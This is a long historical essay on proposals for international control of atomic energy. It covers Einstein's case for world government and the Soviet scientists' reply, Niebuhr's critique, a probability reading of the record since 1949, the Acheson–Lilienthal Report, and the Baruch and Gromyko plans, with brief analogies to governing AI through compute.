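Einstein saw an "either–or" with no room for compromise. He argued that until law and enforcement make a state secure without bombs, a state that regards them as essential to its security will give only lip service to a treaty that takes them away. He therefore thought agreement on atomic energy would have to wait until states gave up some of their sovereignty.

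In the open letter, Einstein proposed three changes to the United Nations. The Security Council should become subordinate to the General Assembly, voters should elect the delegates directly, and the Assembly should stay in session until it had laid the foundations of a world government. If Russia still refused to join after every sincere effort to include it, the other countries should form a partial world government that included at least two-thirds of the world's major industrial areas. This government would have no military secrets, admit Russian observers to all its meetings and let Russia join at any time as an equal. Einstein admitted that he saw "great peril in such a course".

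Four Soviet scientists replied to Einstein in the Moscow magazine New Times late in 1947. They were the physicists Sergei Vavilov, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and Abram Ioffe, and the chemists Alexander Frumkin and Nikolai Semyonov. Their letter, *Doctor Einstein's Mistaken Notions* (Vavilov, Frumkin and colleagues, 1948), reached many Western readers when the Emergency Committee reprinted it in America with Einstein's answer.

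They wrote respectfully about Einstein's motives, but they thought "world government" was a cover for capitalist monopolies that had outgrown their national markets and wanted the whole world. They argued that sovereignty had protected the Soviet people from foreign armies after 1917. They called direct elections to a world assembly a sham, because much of humanity lived in colonies or dependent countries, where governors would in effect choose the delegates, and because millions of Black Americans in the South could not vote. A partial world government without Russia seemed to them little different from what open American imperialists wanted.

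Einstein answered that he understood why Russians wanted to be left alone after the invasions they had suffered, but that isolation would be disastrous for them and for everyone else. He agreed with much of their criticism of capitalism, but found it odd that people who hated anarchy in economic life defended it so passionately between states. Unlimited sovereignty, he wrote, meant that every country kept the right to pursue its aims by war. He granted that governments tend to decay into tyranny, but noted that only a few anarchists conclude that a society can do without government.

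Vavilov and his colleagues were not free to say anything else in print, so their letter is better evidence of the Soviet government's position than of what the four scientists privately believed. Vavilov's brother, the geneticist Nikolai, had died in a Soviet prison in 1943. The same caution applies to an incident in August 1948, when Einstein sent a message to a congress of intellectuals in Poland. According to the Gisborne Herald's *Einstein Questions Warsaw Report* (1948), the text the Poles released left out his sentence saying that only a supranational organisation should be allowed to possess such weapons.

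Still, the letter contains a serious argument. A common authority prevents war between its members by making some of them obey the rest, and the Soviet government could see that it would be outvoted in nearly any assembly the federalists had designed. Einstein had conceded as much when he wrote that Russia might reasonably want a guarantee against a "perennial minority", but he never explained what, other than a veto, could provide that guarantee.

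Einstein also asked the Soviets for a lot of trust when he said that a league with two-thirds of the world's industry must never act as an alliance against the rest. A general in Moscow would still have planned for what the league could do. Einstein's best answer was to make joining attractive to Russia. In letters of 1948 to the psychoanalyst Walter Marseille, who had proposed ways to enforce world peace, he wanted to show Russia that it could gain nothing by aggression and something by joining, according to History News Network's *Albert Einstein's letters on how to deal with the USSR*. This policy was sensible, but it relied partly on deterrence.

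The word "only" is therefore the weak part of this premise. Domestic life gives it some support, since unarmed citizens rely on courts and police, but citizens, unlike nuclear states, cannot threaten one another with retaliation that survives their own deaths. Einstein needed to show that deterrence, treaties and mutual inspection would all eventually fail, but he mostly showed that they were unreliable. Daniel Deudney has since defended a version of the one-world argument that requires binding mutual restraint instead of a world state.

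### Whether people could build it and keep it free

Einstein wanted an American, a Briton and a Russian to draft the constitution of a world government, because he thought a group of six or seven would probably fail. The Russian would present the first draft, to reduce his country's distrust. Smaller nations could join afterwards. The three powers would hand over all their military strength to the new government, which would also receive the secret of the bomb. It could intervene in countries where a minority was oppressing the majority and creating the kind of instability that leads to war. He named Spain and Argentina as examples. He agreed that a minority also ruled the Soviet Union, but exempted it because he did not think its internal conditions threatened peace.

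Einstein said that he feared the tyranny of a world government but feared another war more. If nations did not create a world government by agreement, he expected one to come anyway, after a war or wars that left one power supreme. By 1947 he had added some safeguards to his proposal. He preferred to limit the government to security, though he was not sure this would be possible. He also wanted national forces mixed together and posted away from home, as in the Austro-Hungarian army, so that local loyalties would not influence them.

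The example was a poor one, because that army broke up along national lines in the autumn of 1918, as did the empire. Einstein wanted to forbid any member to secede, and he accepted that this could mean civil war. But if the members had only recently given up atomic bombs and still knew how to make them, a civil war might not be much better than the war he was trying to prevent.

Reinhold Niebuhr, an American theologian who wrote widely on foreign policy, thought the problem lay deeper than the constitution. His two main claims in "The Illusion of World Government", a 1949 article in Foreign Affairs, are that nobody can create a government by decree, except as a tyranny, and that a government has only a limited ability to bind a community together. People obey the law mostly because they already belong to a community that expects it, and police can deal only with the few who disobey. He made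 the same point in *World Community and World Government* (republished 2021), writing that governments "presuppose community" and can perfect it but "cannot create it".

Niebuhr argued that the thirteen American states, which federalists liked to cite as a precedent, already had a common language, a common legal tradition and a war they had fought together. The world of 1949 had some economic interdependence, some sense of common obligation and a shared fear of destruction. He doubted that the fear would help much, because although fear of a common enemy had often united peoples, he knew of no case in which they had formed a community because they were afraid of each other.

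Alan Cranston's answer, that people set up governments because they find it hard to live together, is somewhat persuasive. Many governments are older than the nations they now govern. French and Italian officials spent much of the nineteenth century teaching a national language to people who did not speak it. But the kings and ministers who united those countries relied heavily on armies, the exception Niebuhr had allowed for. To refute Niebuhr, a federalist needs a case in which former enemies agreed to a common government and became a community as a result.

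The European Union is the best candidate for an example of enemies uniting through common institutions. France and West Germany put their coal and steel under a common authority in 1951, six years after the war, and a war between them now seems absurd. But they did it under American protection and in fear of the Soviet Union, and even now the member states keep their own armies. The case supports the view, which Niebuhr accepted, that common institutions can strengthen a weak community. It provides little evidence on whether rivals will hand over their weapons first.

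Einstein came close to conceding Niebuhr's point when he wrote that an appeal to reason would not be enough, and that the cause of peace under law needed the force and zeal of a religion. They still disagreed about time. A world community might take centuries to grow, and Einstein thought the world had a few years. So the strength of Einstein's argument depends largely on how likely nuclear war was.

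### The record since 1949

In the 77 years since the first Soviet nuclear test, the world has had neither a world government nor a nuclear war. Nuclear states have fought one another, but each time their governments kept the fighting limited. American and Soviet pilots shot at each other over Korea, Chinese and Soviet troops clashed on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and again in 2025. Einstein was right that powerful sovereign states would keep fighting, but he expected them to let it go further than they have so far.

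How surprising this record is depends on the yearly risk of nuclear war. Suppose that risk is the same every year, and call it *p*. The chance of getting through one year without a nuclear war is 1 − *p*, so the chance of getting through 77 years is (1 − *p*)^77.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one | Years until a war is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 693 |
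| 1% | 46% | 69 |
| 5% | 2% | 14 |
| 10% | 0.03% | 7 |

A person who thought in 1949 that the yearly risk was 10 per cent should by now have changed their mind. The record since then is about 1,500 times more likely if the risk is 1 per cent than if it is 10 per cent. Even someone who first thought 10 per cent a hundred times more plausible than 1 per cent should now favour 1 per cent by about fifteen to one.

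The record is much less useful for choosing between small risks. It is only twice as likely if the risk is 0.1 per cent a year as if it is 1 per cent, so anyone who had good reasons in 1949 to think one of these estimates more likely can reasonably still think so. The difference matters a lot, because at 1 per cent a child born today would probably live to see a nuclear war, while at 0.1 per cent the chance of one in the next century is under 10 per cent.

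The risk probably was not constant either. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. Suppose the risk was one in three that year and half of one per cent in each of the other 76. The chance of avoiding such a war throughout would be about 46 per cent, the same as with a steady 1 per cent annual risk. That outcome is therefore about equally consistent with a steady low risk and with a lower risk interrupted by one very dangerous month.

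**Near misses.** Several incidents came closer to war than the record alone would suggest:

- On 27 October 1962 American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crewman's account the captain ordered his men to ready it, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, calmed him down.
- On 9 November 1979 screens at the American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed a training exercise into the live system, and officers found no attack when they checked the satellites and radars.
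- On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would not begin with only five.

These incidents can be read as luck, since Petrov had to guess, or as evidence that the safeguards worked, since in every case somebody checked or doubted before anyone fired. Estimating the probability of war from them requires judging how likely each was to end in one, and people differ enormously on that. If there were six and each had a one in ten chance of ending in war, the world had a 53 per cent chance of getting through them all. If each had a one in a thousand chance, the world was never in much danger from them. Either way, the near misses show a route to war that Brodie's reasoning does not cover, because none of these officers would have wanted to start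 one.

A second difficulty is that only survivors can look back at the record. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone looking back would find that none had happened, whatever the risk was. In that case, the absence of nuclear war would be no evidence that the risk was low.

How much this matters depends on how many people would survive a war. Of ten thousand histories since 1949, each with a 10 per cent risk of war every year, only about three would reach 2026 without one. If a war leaves a third of the population alive, as Einstein guessed in 1945, only about one in 1,100 of the people alive across all these histories would have 77 years without war behind them. Even if a war leaves one person in a hundred alive, only about 3 per cent would. The record would stop being surprising only if a war left about one person in ten thousand alive. Some philosophers reject this way of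 counting, but on the main alternative, which considers only whether anyone survives to observe the record, it remains fully surprising unless a war kills everyone.

Smaller events avoid the problem almost entirely. A single bomb dropped on one city would leave billions of people to remember it, and no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. This is good evidence that the risk of deliberate, limited use has been low, but weaker evidence about the risk of war from a false alarm, since a government that believed hundreds of missiles were coming might launch many of its own at once.

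None of this contradicts Einstein's claim that war would come in time, because he gave no date. If the yearly risk stays constant, however small it is, a nuclear war eventually becomes nearly certain. But the claim fails if the risk falls fast enough. If it began at 1 per cent a year and halved every twenty years, the chance of there ever being a nuclear war would be about one in four. So whether war is inevitable depends on whether rival states can keep reducing the risk without a world government, and Einstein thought they could not.

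The size of the risk also affects the choice he made between war and tyranny. If the risk was 10 per cent a year, almost any world government that kept the peace would have been worth accepting. If it was 0.1 per cent, a government with even a modest chance of becoming a permanent despotism, or of breaking up in an atomic civil war, could easily have been more dangerous than having none.

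## International ownership of dangerous atomic work: the Acheson–Lilienthal Report

Einstein thought states would have to give up some of their sovereignty before they could agree on atomic energy. Early in 1946, five consultants to the American government started with atomic energy instead. They proposed no changes to armies or parliaments, and asked what an international body would have to own to prevent any state from building an atomic bomb in secret.

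Secretary of State James Byrnes had appointed a committee on 7 January to advise on controls that would protect the United States if it negotiated at the UN. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired it. The other members were General Groves, the former assistant secretary of war John McCloy, and Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed much of the country's wartime science. The committee soon decided that it could not design safeguards without a larger plan, and asked the consultants to write one. David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. Chester Barnard was president of the New Jersey telephone company, Charles Thomas and Harry Winne were vice presidents of Monsanto and General Electric, and Oppenheimer was the only physicist.

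They worked almost full time for seven weeks and visited Oak Ridge, where the wartime project had enriched uranium, and Los Alamos, where it had designed the bomb. They had expected to list several possible schemes and recommend none, but they agreed on one, which the State Department published on 28 March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). The department offered it as a basis for discussion, not as American policy.

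### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants unanimously rejected the idea they started from, which most people shared in 1945. Under it, nations would promise not to make atomic bombs, and inspectors would check that they kept the promise.

Most of the work that leads to a reactor also leads to a bomb, so inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards and judge what the operators meant to do with the product. An inspector at a reactor that makes plutonium would see the same machine whether the government wanted electricity or weapons. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they were inspecting, because techniques were changing quickly and nobody can look for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. An agency that only inspected would do no research, and would fall behind governments that had a reason to hide their discoveries.

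A diffusion plant enriches uranium by forcing it, as a gas, through very fine barriers. The consultants estimated that if a nation ran one, an international agency would need 300 inspectors there to have any real hope of preventing theft. The inspectors would check people of every rank, as well as meters and accounts, and the agency would also have to track where scientists, and probably even students, were working. The consultants expected Americans to hate this as much as anyone else. Some officials would obstruct or bribe the inspectors, others would be accused of it, and every incident could become a quarrel between governments.

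The consultants also doubted that good people would want the work, which consisted of auditing and looking for bad faith. They thought it might appeal to the sort of man who had enforced Prohibition in the 1920s. Able young people went to growing industries such as the airlines.

The consultants' main objection to inspection was that it would leave the rivalry between states in place. A government that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own, and inspectors who question its good faith every day will not reassure it. Inspection would therefore reproduce the security dilemma it was meant to solve, and the consultants thought no amount of technical skill could make up for that.

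Oppenheimer (1946) added in *Atomic Explosives* that even if peaceful and military work had nothing in common, the world would still have no machinery to make a ban on national weapons effective. He therefore saw a deeper difficulty than the overlap between the two. If he was right, international ownership could not be a complete answer either, because someone would still have to be willing to act against a government that broke the rules.

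A 1972 study published by the U.S. House of Representatives notes that the case against inspection began from technical facts but rested largely on political and social judgements. Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 have since tested some of those judgements. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a few hundred inspectors to check nationally owned reactors and enrichment plants around the world. It missed Iraq's secret enrichment programme, which came to light only after the war of 1991, and North Korea expelled its inspectors and later tested a bomb. But nearly all the states that promised not to build bombs have kept the promise. The consultants seem to have underrated inspection for countries that do not badly want a bomb. However, they worried mostly about great powers that did, and the treaty lets five of those keep their weapons, so its record provides little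 evidence about their main case.

### Uranium as the point of control

The alternative came from the fact that only the lightest and heaviest nuclei release energy on a large scale. The lightest do so by joining together, as in the sun, and the consultants did not expect anyone to reproduce this on Earth in the foreseeable future. They were wrong, since the United States exploded a hydrogen device in 1952. But the device needed a fission explosion to set it off, so their practical conclusion still held.

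Uranium is the only reasonably abundant natural substance that can sustain a fission chain reaction. Thorium cannot do so alone, but a reactor that starts with enough uranium can turn it into an explosive. The consultants therefore wanted to control uranium, and thorium too in case some uranium escaped control. They saw no evidence that atomic energy would soon come from common materials such as clay, as a high official had reportedly predicted, which would have made their scheme unworkable. They claimed only that their plan would hold for the next decade or two. Rich ores occur in few places, which limited the ground to survey. Some people who want to control AI now look for a similar bottleneck in compute, the specialised chips and computing power needed to train advanced systems.

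The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body under the UN that would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and build and operate every plant that could make bomb material. No nation or company would have the legal right to do any of this.

The advantage is clearest for a mine. If nations mined uranium and promised to use it peacefully, an inspector would have to find out where the ore went and why. If only the Authority could mine, any other uranium mine would itself be a violation. Barnard and colleagues compared such a mine to a red light, because other governments would not need to wait for evidence that someone was going to misuse the ore. The same would hold for an enrichment plant or a reactor making plutonium. Inspectors would need to establish only whether such a facility existed, not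 what a government intended to do with it.

The Authority would still have to detect secret work. The consultants admitted that a determined government might hide one operation by camouflage or in a remote place. But they thought it could not hide a whole programme, which would need a mine, a refinery, a very large plant and a weapons laboratory. The Authority's geologists would have a permanent right to resurvey any region. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then request access. The consultants did not say what would happen if the state refused, though a refusal would also be a warning.

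This is plausible for a country already open to foreigners, but the Soviet Union was not. In 1946 it was mining uranium in occupied Germany and in Czechoslovakia, and had begun building closed atomic towns that Western governments knew very little about. The survey would have had to reach those places early, before anyone had reason to trust the system.

Besides policing, the Authority would look for new ores, design better reactors, produce electricity and sell by-products such as radium. The consultants counted on this work to attract good scientists and to keep the Authority ahead of anyone trying to deceive it. Engineers who came to advise the operators of a licensed reactor would learn more than formal inspectors could. The Authority could also make its own work easy to check, for example by not mining a deposit whose output would be hard to audit.

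An organ of the UN, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee the Atomic Development Authority roughly as congressional committees oversee American agencies. The chapter on organisation, which the Atomic Archive reproduces, leaves many other questions open, including how to compensate mine owners and what to charge for the electricity. The consultants thought all of this manageable. Their confidence deserves some weight because four of them were senior executives of large companies or of a public utility, but no corporation has ever had to decide which of several rival great powers gets the next plutonium reactor.

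Oppenheimer remarked at Bernard Baruch's home on 5 April that the task was easier because only the United States had vested interests in the field, according to *Memorandum of Conversation* by John Hancock, a banker on the delegation that Baruch was about to lead at the UN. This advantage would not last, because once other countries had built atomic industries, the Authority would have had to take those over too.

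### Six tests for any plan

The consultants listed six criteria that any system of safeguards had to meet, and the same criteria can apply to proposals for an AI steward.

| Criterion | How the Authority was meant to meet it |
|---|---|
| (a) It reduces enforcement to a manageable size | Inspectors look mainly for mines and plants that should not exist |
| (b) It gives clear and reliable danger signals, early enough for other nations to act | Any national mine or dangerous plant is a signal, and so is the seizure of one |
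| (c) If it fails, a nation such as the United States is still relatively secure compared with any other | Plants stand in several countries, and the American ones stay where they are |
| (d) It is not merely negative and police-like | The Authority does research and develops peaceful uses |
| (e) It can cope with new dangers | The Authority keeps redrawing the line between dangerous and safe work |
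| (f) It involves international action and minimises rivalry in dangerous work | Nations no longer compete for uranium |

By the consultants' reasoning, a ban enforced by inspectors fails at least (a), (d) and (f). It probably fails (b) too, because a diverted shipment of plutonium is hard to tell from an accounting error.

In (c), "relatively secure" could mean no worse off than any other nation. Every nation can be secure in that sense at the same time, and an even spread of plants would provide it. The phrase could also mean better off than every other nation, which only one can be. The consultants seem to have meant the first for the finished system and the second for the years before that.

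Criterion (d) contains the unusual claim that a body which only forbids things will do so badly. American experience gives good reason to doubt this. The United States had its own Atomic Energy Commission both promote and regulate atomic power, and Congress split the agency in 1974, partly because critics thought the promoters had too much influence over the regulators. The consultants did not discuss this conflict. It might have mattered less in an Authority that worried mainly about theft rather than accidents, but staff who were proud of their reactors could have been slow to close one that was hard to guard.

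### Safe and dangerous work

They still did not want the Authority to run everything. They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 of sufficient quality and quantity, and turning these into a weapon. Solving one problem was enough, so mining counted as dangerous although nobody can make a bomb from ore alone. A plant also counted if minor changes in how it ran would let it make bomb material. This gave the following division:

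- Only the Authority could prospect for, mine and refine uranium (and, to a lesser extent, thorium), enrich uranium, run reactors that make plutonium, extract the plutonium, and do research on atomic explosives.
- Nations, universities and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine and science without restriction.
- They could also run small research reactors under licence, on fuel leased from the Authority.
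- With somewhat more supervision, they could run power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, which the consultants considered a marginal case.

The last item on the Authority's own list is surprising, because only employees of an international body could legally have studied atomic bombs. The consultants argued that a ban on such research would be hard to enforce, and that it would be dangerous if nobody knew what new bombs were possible. They expected the line between safe and dangerous work to shift as knowledge grew, and wanted the Authority to have the expertise to redraw it.

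The licensed reactors depended on denaturing, or mixing bomb material with another isotope of the same element. The mixture still works as reactor fuel but works poorly or not at all as an explosive. Isotopes of one element behave alike in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. Separating them would require a plant of the same general type as those at Oak Ridge, though smaller. The consultants thought a government that took the denatured fuel from a power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

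Newspapers and politicians claimed more for denaturing than this, and General Groves called together Manhattan Project scientists to correct them. Twelve signed a statement, which the State Department released on 9 April and the Atomic Archive reproduces. The signers included Oppenheimer, Thomas, Hans Bethe, Luis Alvarez and Glenn Seaborg. They wrote that a system based only on denaturing could not provide adequate safety, and that in some cases denaturing would only make a bomb much weaker. A country without separation plants would probably need one to three years to build them and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. A country that already had such plants might need only months. So unless other governments were reasonably sure that no such plants existed, they should not count on having even a year.

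For security reasons, neither document named the denaturing isotopes. For uranium the obvious one is uranium-238, and modern power reactors run on uranium mixed with it. But most of the enrichment work has already been done in such fuel, so anyone with an enrichment plant would have much less left to do to reach weapons grade. Even the "safe" power reactors would have made some plutonium from the uranium-238. Denaturing worked less well for plutonium. The American government announced in 1977 that it had exploded a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962.

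### What happens if a state seizes its plants

The Authority's plants would have to stand on some nation's soil, and the consultants did not think the Authority could defend them. A UN guard might be useful, but only as a token. Instead, the charter would include a plan for spreading mines, plants and stockpiles among the nations so that none gained an advantage from those within its borders. The host could choose the exact site and would receive the electricity at the edge of the plant, but the choice of host country would be made on strategic grounds. In 1946 all the large plants were American, and the consultants accepted that other nations had no protection except American good intentions or a secret programme of their own.

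Once the system was in full operation, if a government sent troops into the enrichment plant and plutonium reactor on its territory, the guards could not stop them. But some of the staff would be foreigners, and within hours their governments would hear from them or notice their silence. Nobody would have to interpret satellite pictures or argue about intentions, because there would be no lawful reason for the seizure.

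A government that seized the Authority's plants would still have no bombs. The Authority would have kept stocks small and denatured them where it could, and the plants might have to run differently to make bomb material. The government would then have to produce weapons its scientists had never worked on, because the law forbade it. The consultants expected it to need a year or more to make enough bombs to have an important influence on a war, so the seizure would give no immediate advantage. It would also warn everyone, and other major powers could use that time to take over the plants on their own soil and start the same work.

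This is a form of deterrence, although the consultants did not use the word. In Brodie's version an attacker expects retaliation at once, and here it expects its rivals to rearm as fast as it does. But the example has several weak points:

- The twelve scientists' longer estimate assumed that a country had no separation plants, and this government has just captured one. By their reckoning it might be months from significant production.
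- The consultants' year applies to enough bombs to influence a war. If everyone else has given up atomic weapons, a handful could be enough to threaten several capitals.
- The government picks the date. It could secretly design a bomb and make the parts that contain no uranium beforehand, which is illegal but easier to hide than a mine. Six months of preparation would put it six months ahead.
- The plan protects the major powers. A small country without a plant has nothing to take over, and must rely on larger ones.

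Centrifuges have also shortened the warning time. By Holdren's figures, the centrifuges that supply one large reactor could make enough bomb-grade uranium for a weapon in about a week or less if a government fed them reactor fuel instead of natural uranium. This estimate excludes the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges and build the weapon. The old diffusion plants took much longer to change over.

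Spreading the plants would also have given an atomic industry, and trained people to run it, to countries that had neither. If the Authority broke down, more states would then have been close to a bomb than before. The consultants thought this safer than a race among national programmes. Their argument is reasonable, since they expected other countries to reach that point within five to twenty years anyway, and the plan would be the worse choice only if the race was avoidable.

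The consultants also left open what the other nations should do after the alarm. According to a history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific information, they deliberately said nothing about enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch later added punishments. Oppenheimer told Hancock that the American people would act quickly if some nation broke the rules. Hancock was not convinced, noting that everyone had known about German and Japanese rearmament before the war and had not even prepared. He called this the crux of the issue, and he had a point, because a clear signal removes uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing but does not ensure that governments will act.

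### The order of the steps

The consultants assumed that moving from an American monopoly to this balance would take years. Control of raw materials had to come first, because the rest of the system depended on it. The Authority could start its own laboratories and license small research reactors at about the same time. The United States could then transfer Oak Ridge, the Hanford plutonium plant, Los Alamos and its existing bombs at whatever pace the nations negotiated.

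Information had to move in stages as well. In the letter that introduced the consultants' work, Acheson's committee described at least four points of disclosure:

1. While the UN and national parliaments debated the plan, the United States would release what they needed to judge whether it could work.
2. When the Authority came into existence, it would receive most of the remaining science, but no industrial know-how and nothing on the construction of the bomb.
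3. When it was ready to run plants, it would receive the know-how.
4. When it took over research on explosives, at the last stage, it would learn how to build the bomb.

The first disclosure was the risky one because it would come before inspections began. The committee estimated that the information might save up to a year for a nation with the industry, scientists and raw materials to build a bomb within five years. A slower programme would gain little. The committee seriously doubted that any nation other than Britain and Canada could build a bomb within five years.

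The committee's members had disagreed before about how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb. According to the study published by the U.S. House of Representatives, Bush and Conant estimated in 1945 that it would need three or four years, while Groves estimated twenty. All three signed the letter, and its cautious wording may be a compromise between them. The Soviet test came a little over three years after the letter. Klaus Fuchs had already given Soviet intelligence a description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, so the first disclosure would probably have told the Soviet government very little.

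The consultants had a good argument that the initial disclosures to the UN would do the United States little harm. In December 1945, a committee of seven scientists, including Oppenheimer, had sorted American atomic secrets into those to publish immediately, those to publish eventually, and those to keep unless effective international control existed. The committee had considered only American interests. Everything the consultants listed as necessary for the UN to know at the start was already public or belonged to the first two groups.

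The Acheson–Lilienthal Report set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. The committee stressed in its letter that production did not have to stop when Washington proposed the plan, or even when the Authority opened. American production would have to end at some stage, but the American government would decide when, based on the world situation. If the system collapsed during the transition, Oak Ridge and Hanford would still be on American soil. The consultants assured readers that the United States would then be in a favourable position "at all times during the transition period" (text at the Atomic Archive).

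The Acheson–Lilienthal Report held that the transition schedule might decide whether other nations accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked once they had. This distinction conveniently left the hardest part of the problem outside the report's task. Whoever disarms first is exposed, and under the plan the United States would disarm last. Other countries would have to admit foreign geologists at the start, while the Americans kept adding to their stockpile until an unspecified date. The Soviet government could have thought the finished system fair and still refused to take the first step.

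Oppenheimer wrote in June 1946 that international control was not compatible with absolute national sovereignty, in a passage that Common Dreams quotes. According to the Global Governance Forum, he also told Baruch that an effective plan needed "an appropriate delegation of national sovereignty". In the April conversation he called the proposed system entirely incompatible with the existing Russian one. He advised making the Soviet government an honourable offer anyway, to find out whether it was willing to cooperate.

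## Punishment without a veto: the Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Bernard Baruch, who had to present that offer to the Soviet government, thought the consultants' plan was incomplete. He was a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, and Truman chose him largely because Congress trusted him. According to Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US House of Representatives, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing. In return, Baruch had to state in writing that there would be no treaty and no disclosure of secrets without safeguards. He complained that publishing the Acheson–Lilienthal Report had made him a "messenger boy". The consultants declined to stay on under him.

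Baruch accepted most of the consultants' plan but objected that it would only warn the world of a violation. The consultants agreed, but told him that absolute security was unattainable. Baruch thought the plan might give only three months' warning, and he wanted the treaty to settle in advance what would happen next. He had first hoped to negotiate the abolition of all weapons, but Secretary of State Byrnes refused. Truman approved a narrower demand, for penalties that no great power could veto. Baruch also consulted the military chiefs, and Dwight Eisenhower and Chester Nimitz doubted that such penalties would work or that other countries would accept them.

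### What Baruch proposed

On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the Commission that its members had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead". In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he named five acts that the treaty should punish:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb illegally;
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or had licensed;
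- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one.

Baruch did not specify the penalties. Nations could make them as serious as they liked, as long as they were as immediate and certain as possible. He suggested that individuals could also be held responsible, on the principles that Allied judges were then applying to German leaders at Nuremberg. The fourth offence was so broad that a provincial official might have committed it by turning away one of the Authority's geologists.

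Baruch said bluntly that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". His reason was that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, which he thought left too little time for a long debate in the Security Council.

He also fixed the order of events more firmly than the consultants had. The nations would first agree on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set up the punishments. The United States would only then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority full information on producing atomic energy. In July Truman wrote to Baruch that Americans should not "throw away our gun" until they were sure the rest of the world could not arm against them.

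### What Gromyko proposed

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a draft convention that reversed this order. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, states would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, destroy their existing stocks within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violations severely. Meanwhile, one committee would study the exchange of scientific information and another how to prevent harmful uses. Gromyko said the veto "should be retained in any circumstances".

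Only the United States had bombs to destroy. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, put the American stockpile at fewer than twenty bombs as late as 1947, so three months was probably enough to take them apart. But under Gromyko's timetable, the bombs could be gone three months before other countries had to outlaw building new ones, and nobody would yet be inspecting their factories.

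The historian Joseph Nogee, whom Wu quotes, thought the Soviet proposal was only a few principles and a suggestion for committees, not a plan. That seems right for June 1946, though the Soviet government added some detail later.

| Question | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| What would the international body own? | It would own or manage all plants making dangerous amounts of bomb material, and their product. Its control of mines would vary from place to place | Nothing |
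| Who would inspect? | The Authority's staff, with free entry to every country | Nobody at first. In 1947 the Soviet side offered periodic inspection of declared plants |
| Who would punish? | The Security Council, without a veto | Each state under its own law, and the Security Council, with a veto |
| Who would disarm first? | The United States, but only after controls and penalties were working | The United States, within three months |
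| When would states share knowledge? | In stages, mostly after they had ratified the treaty | As soon as a committee had worked out how |
| Who could study atomic explosives? | Only the Authority | The Soviet side later questioned whether even the Authority should |

Baruch had weakened the consultants' rule that any national uranium mine would be a violation. Fred Searls, the mining engineer on his delegation, doubted that anyone could manage every source of uranium, and mining executives told Baruch that an international owner would disrupt wages and cause discontent. Baruch therefore proposed that the Authority have "dominion" over raw materials, a word vague enough to allow national or private mines under licence. The Commission's first report said that the Authority did not have to own mines. The existence of a national mine would then no longer be a warning, and inspectors would have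 to track the ore, which the consultants had hoped to avoid. Enrichment plants and plutonium reactors in national hands would still be clear violations.

The two governments also disagreed about whether foreign inspectors could enter a country. In July Gromyko said that the proposed inspection was incompatible with state sovereignty and that the only real method of control was cooperation within the United Nations. Baruch replied in October that every treaty reduces sovereignty a little and that states sign treaties because they benefit.

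The order of disarmament was at least as serious a problem. Baruch kept the consultants' order, in which foreign geologists would survey Soviet uranium while the Americans still had their bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would lose little by stopping partway through. In the final version of the plan, the Commission was to decide when each stage was complete, so a majority could have told the Americans that it was their turn to disarm. But the Americans would still have had the bombs, and nobody could have made them comply.

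Gromyko, like Baruch, was asking the other side to go first. The United States would have had to give up its bombs and then trust the Soviet government to accept controls. Vannevar Bush had warned Acheson's committee that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept a large army.

### The vote and the end of the Commission

Several members welcomed the American plan at once. The British delegate, Alexander Cadogan, endorsed immediate penalties, and the Chinese and Mexican delegates wanted to remove the veto. On 1 July, less than three weeks after the Commission first met, the United States began testing atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. Later that month Gromyko rejected the American plan in whole and in part.

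The Commission then asked its scientists whether effective control was possible. They reported in October that they had found no scientific reason to think it was technologically infeasible, and left the political questions to others. The Soviet representative called their conclusions "hypothetical and conditional" because the information, most of which had come from the Americans, was limited and incomplete.

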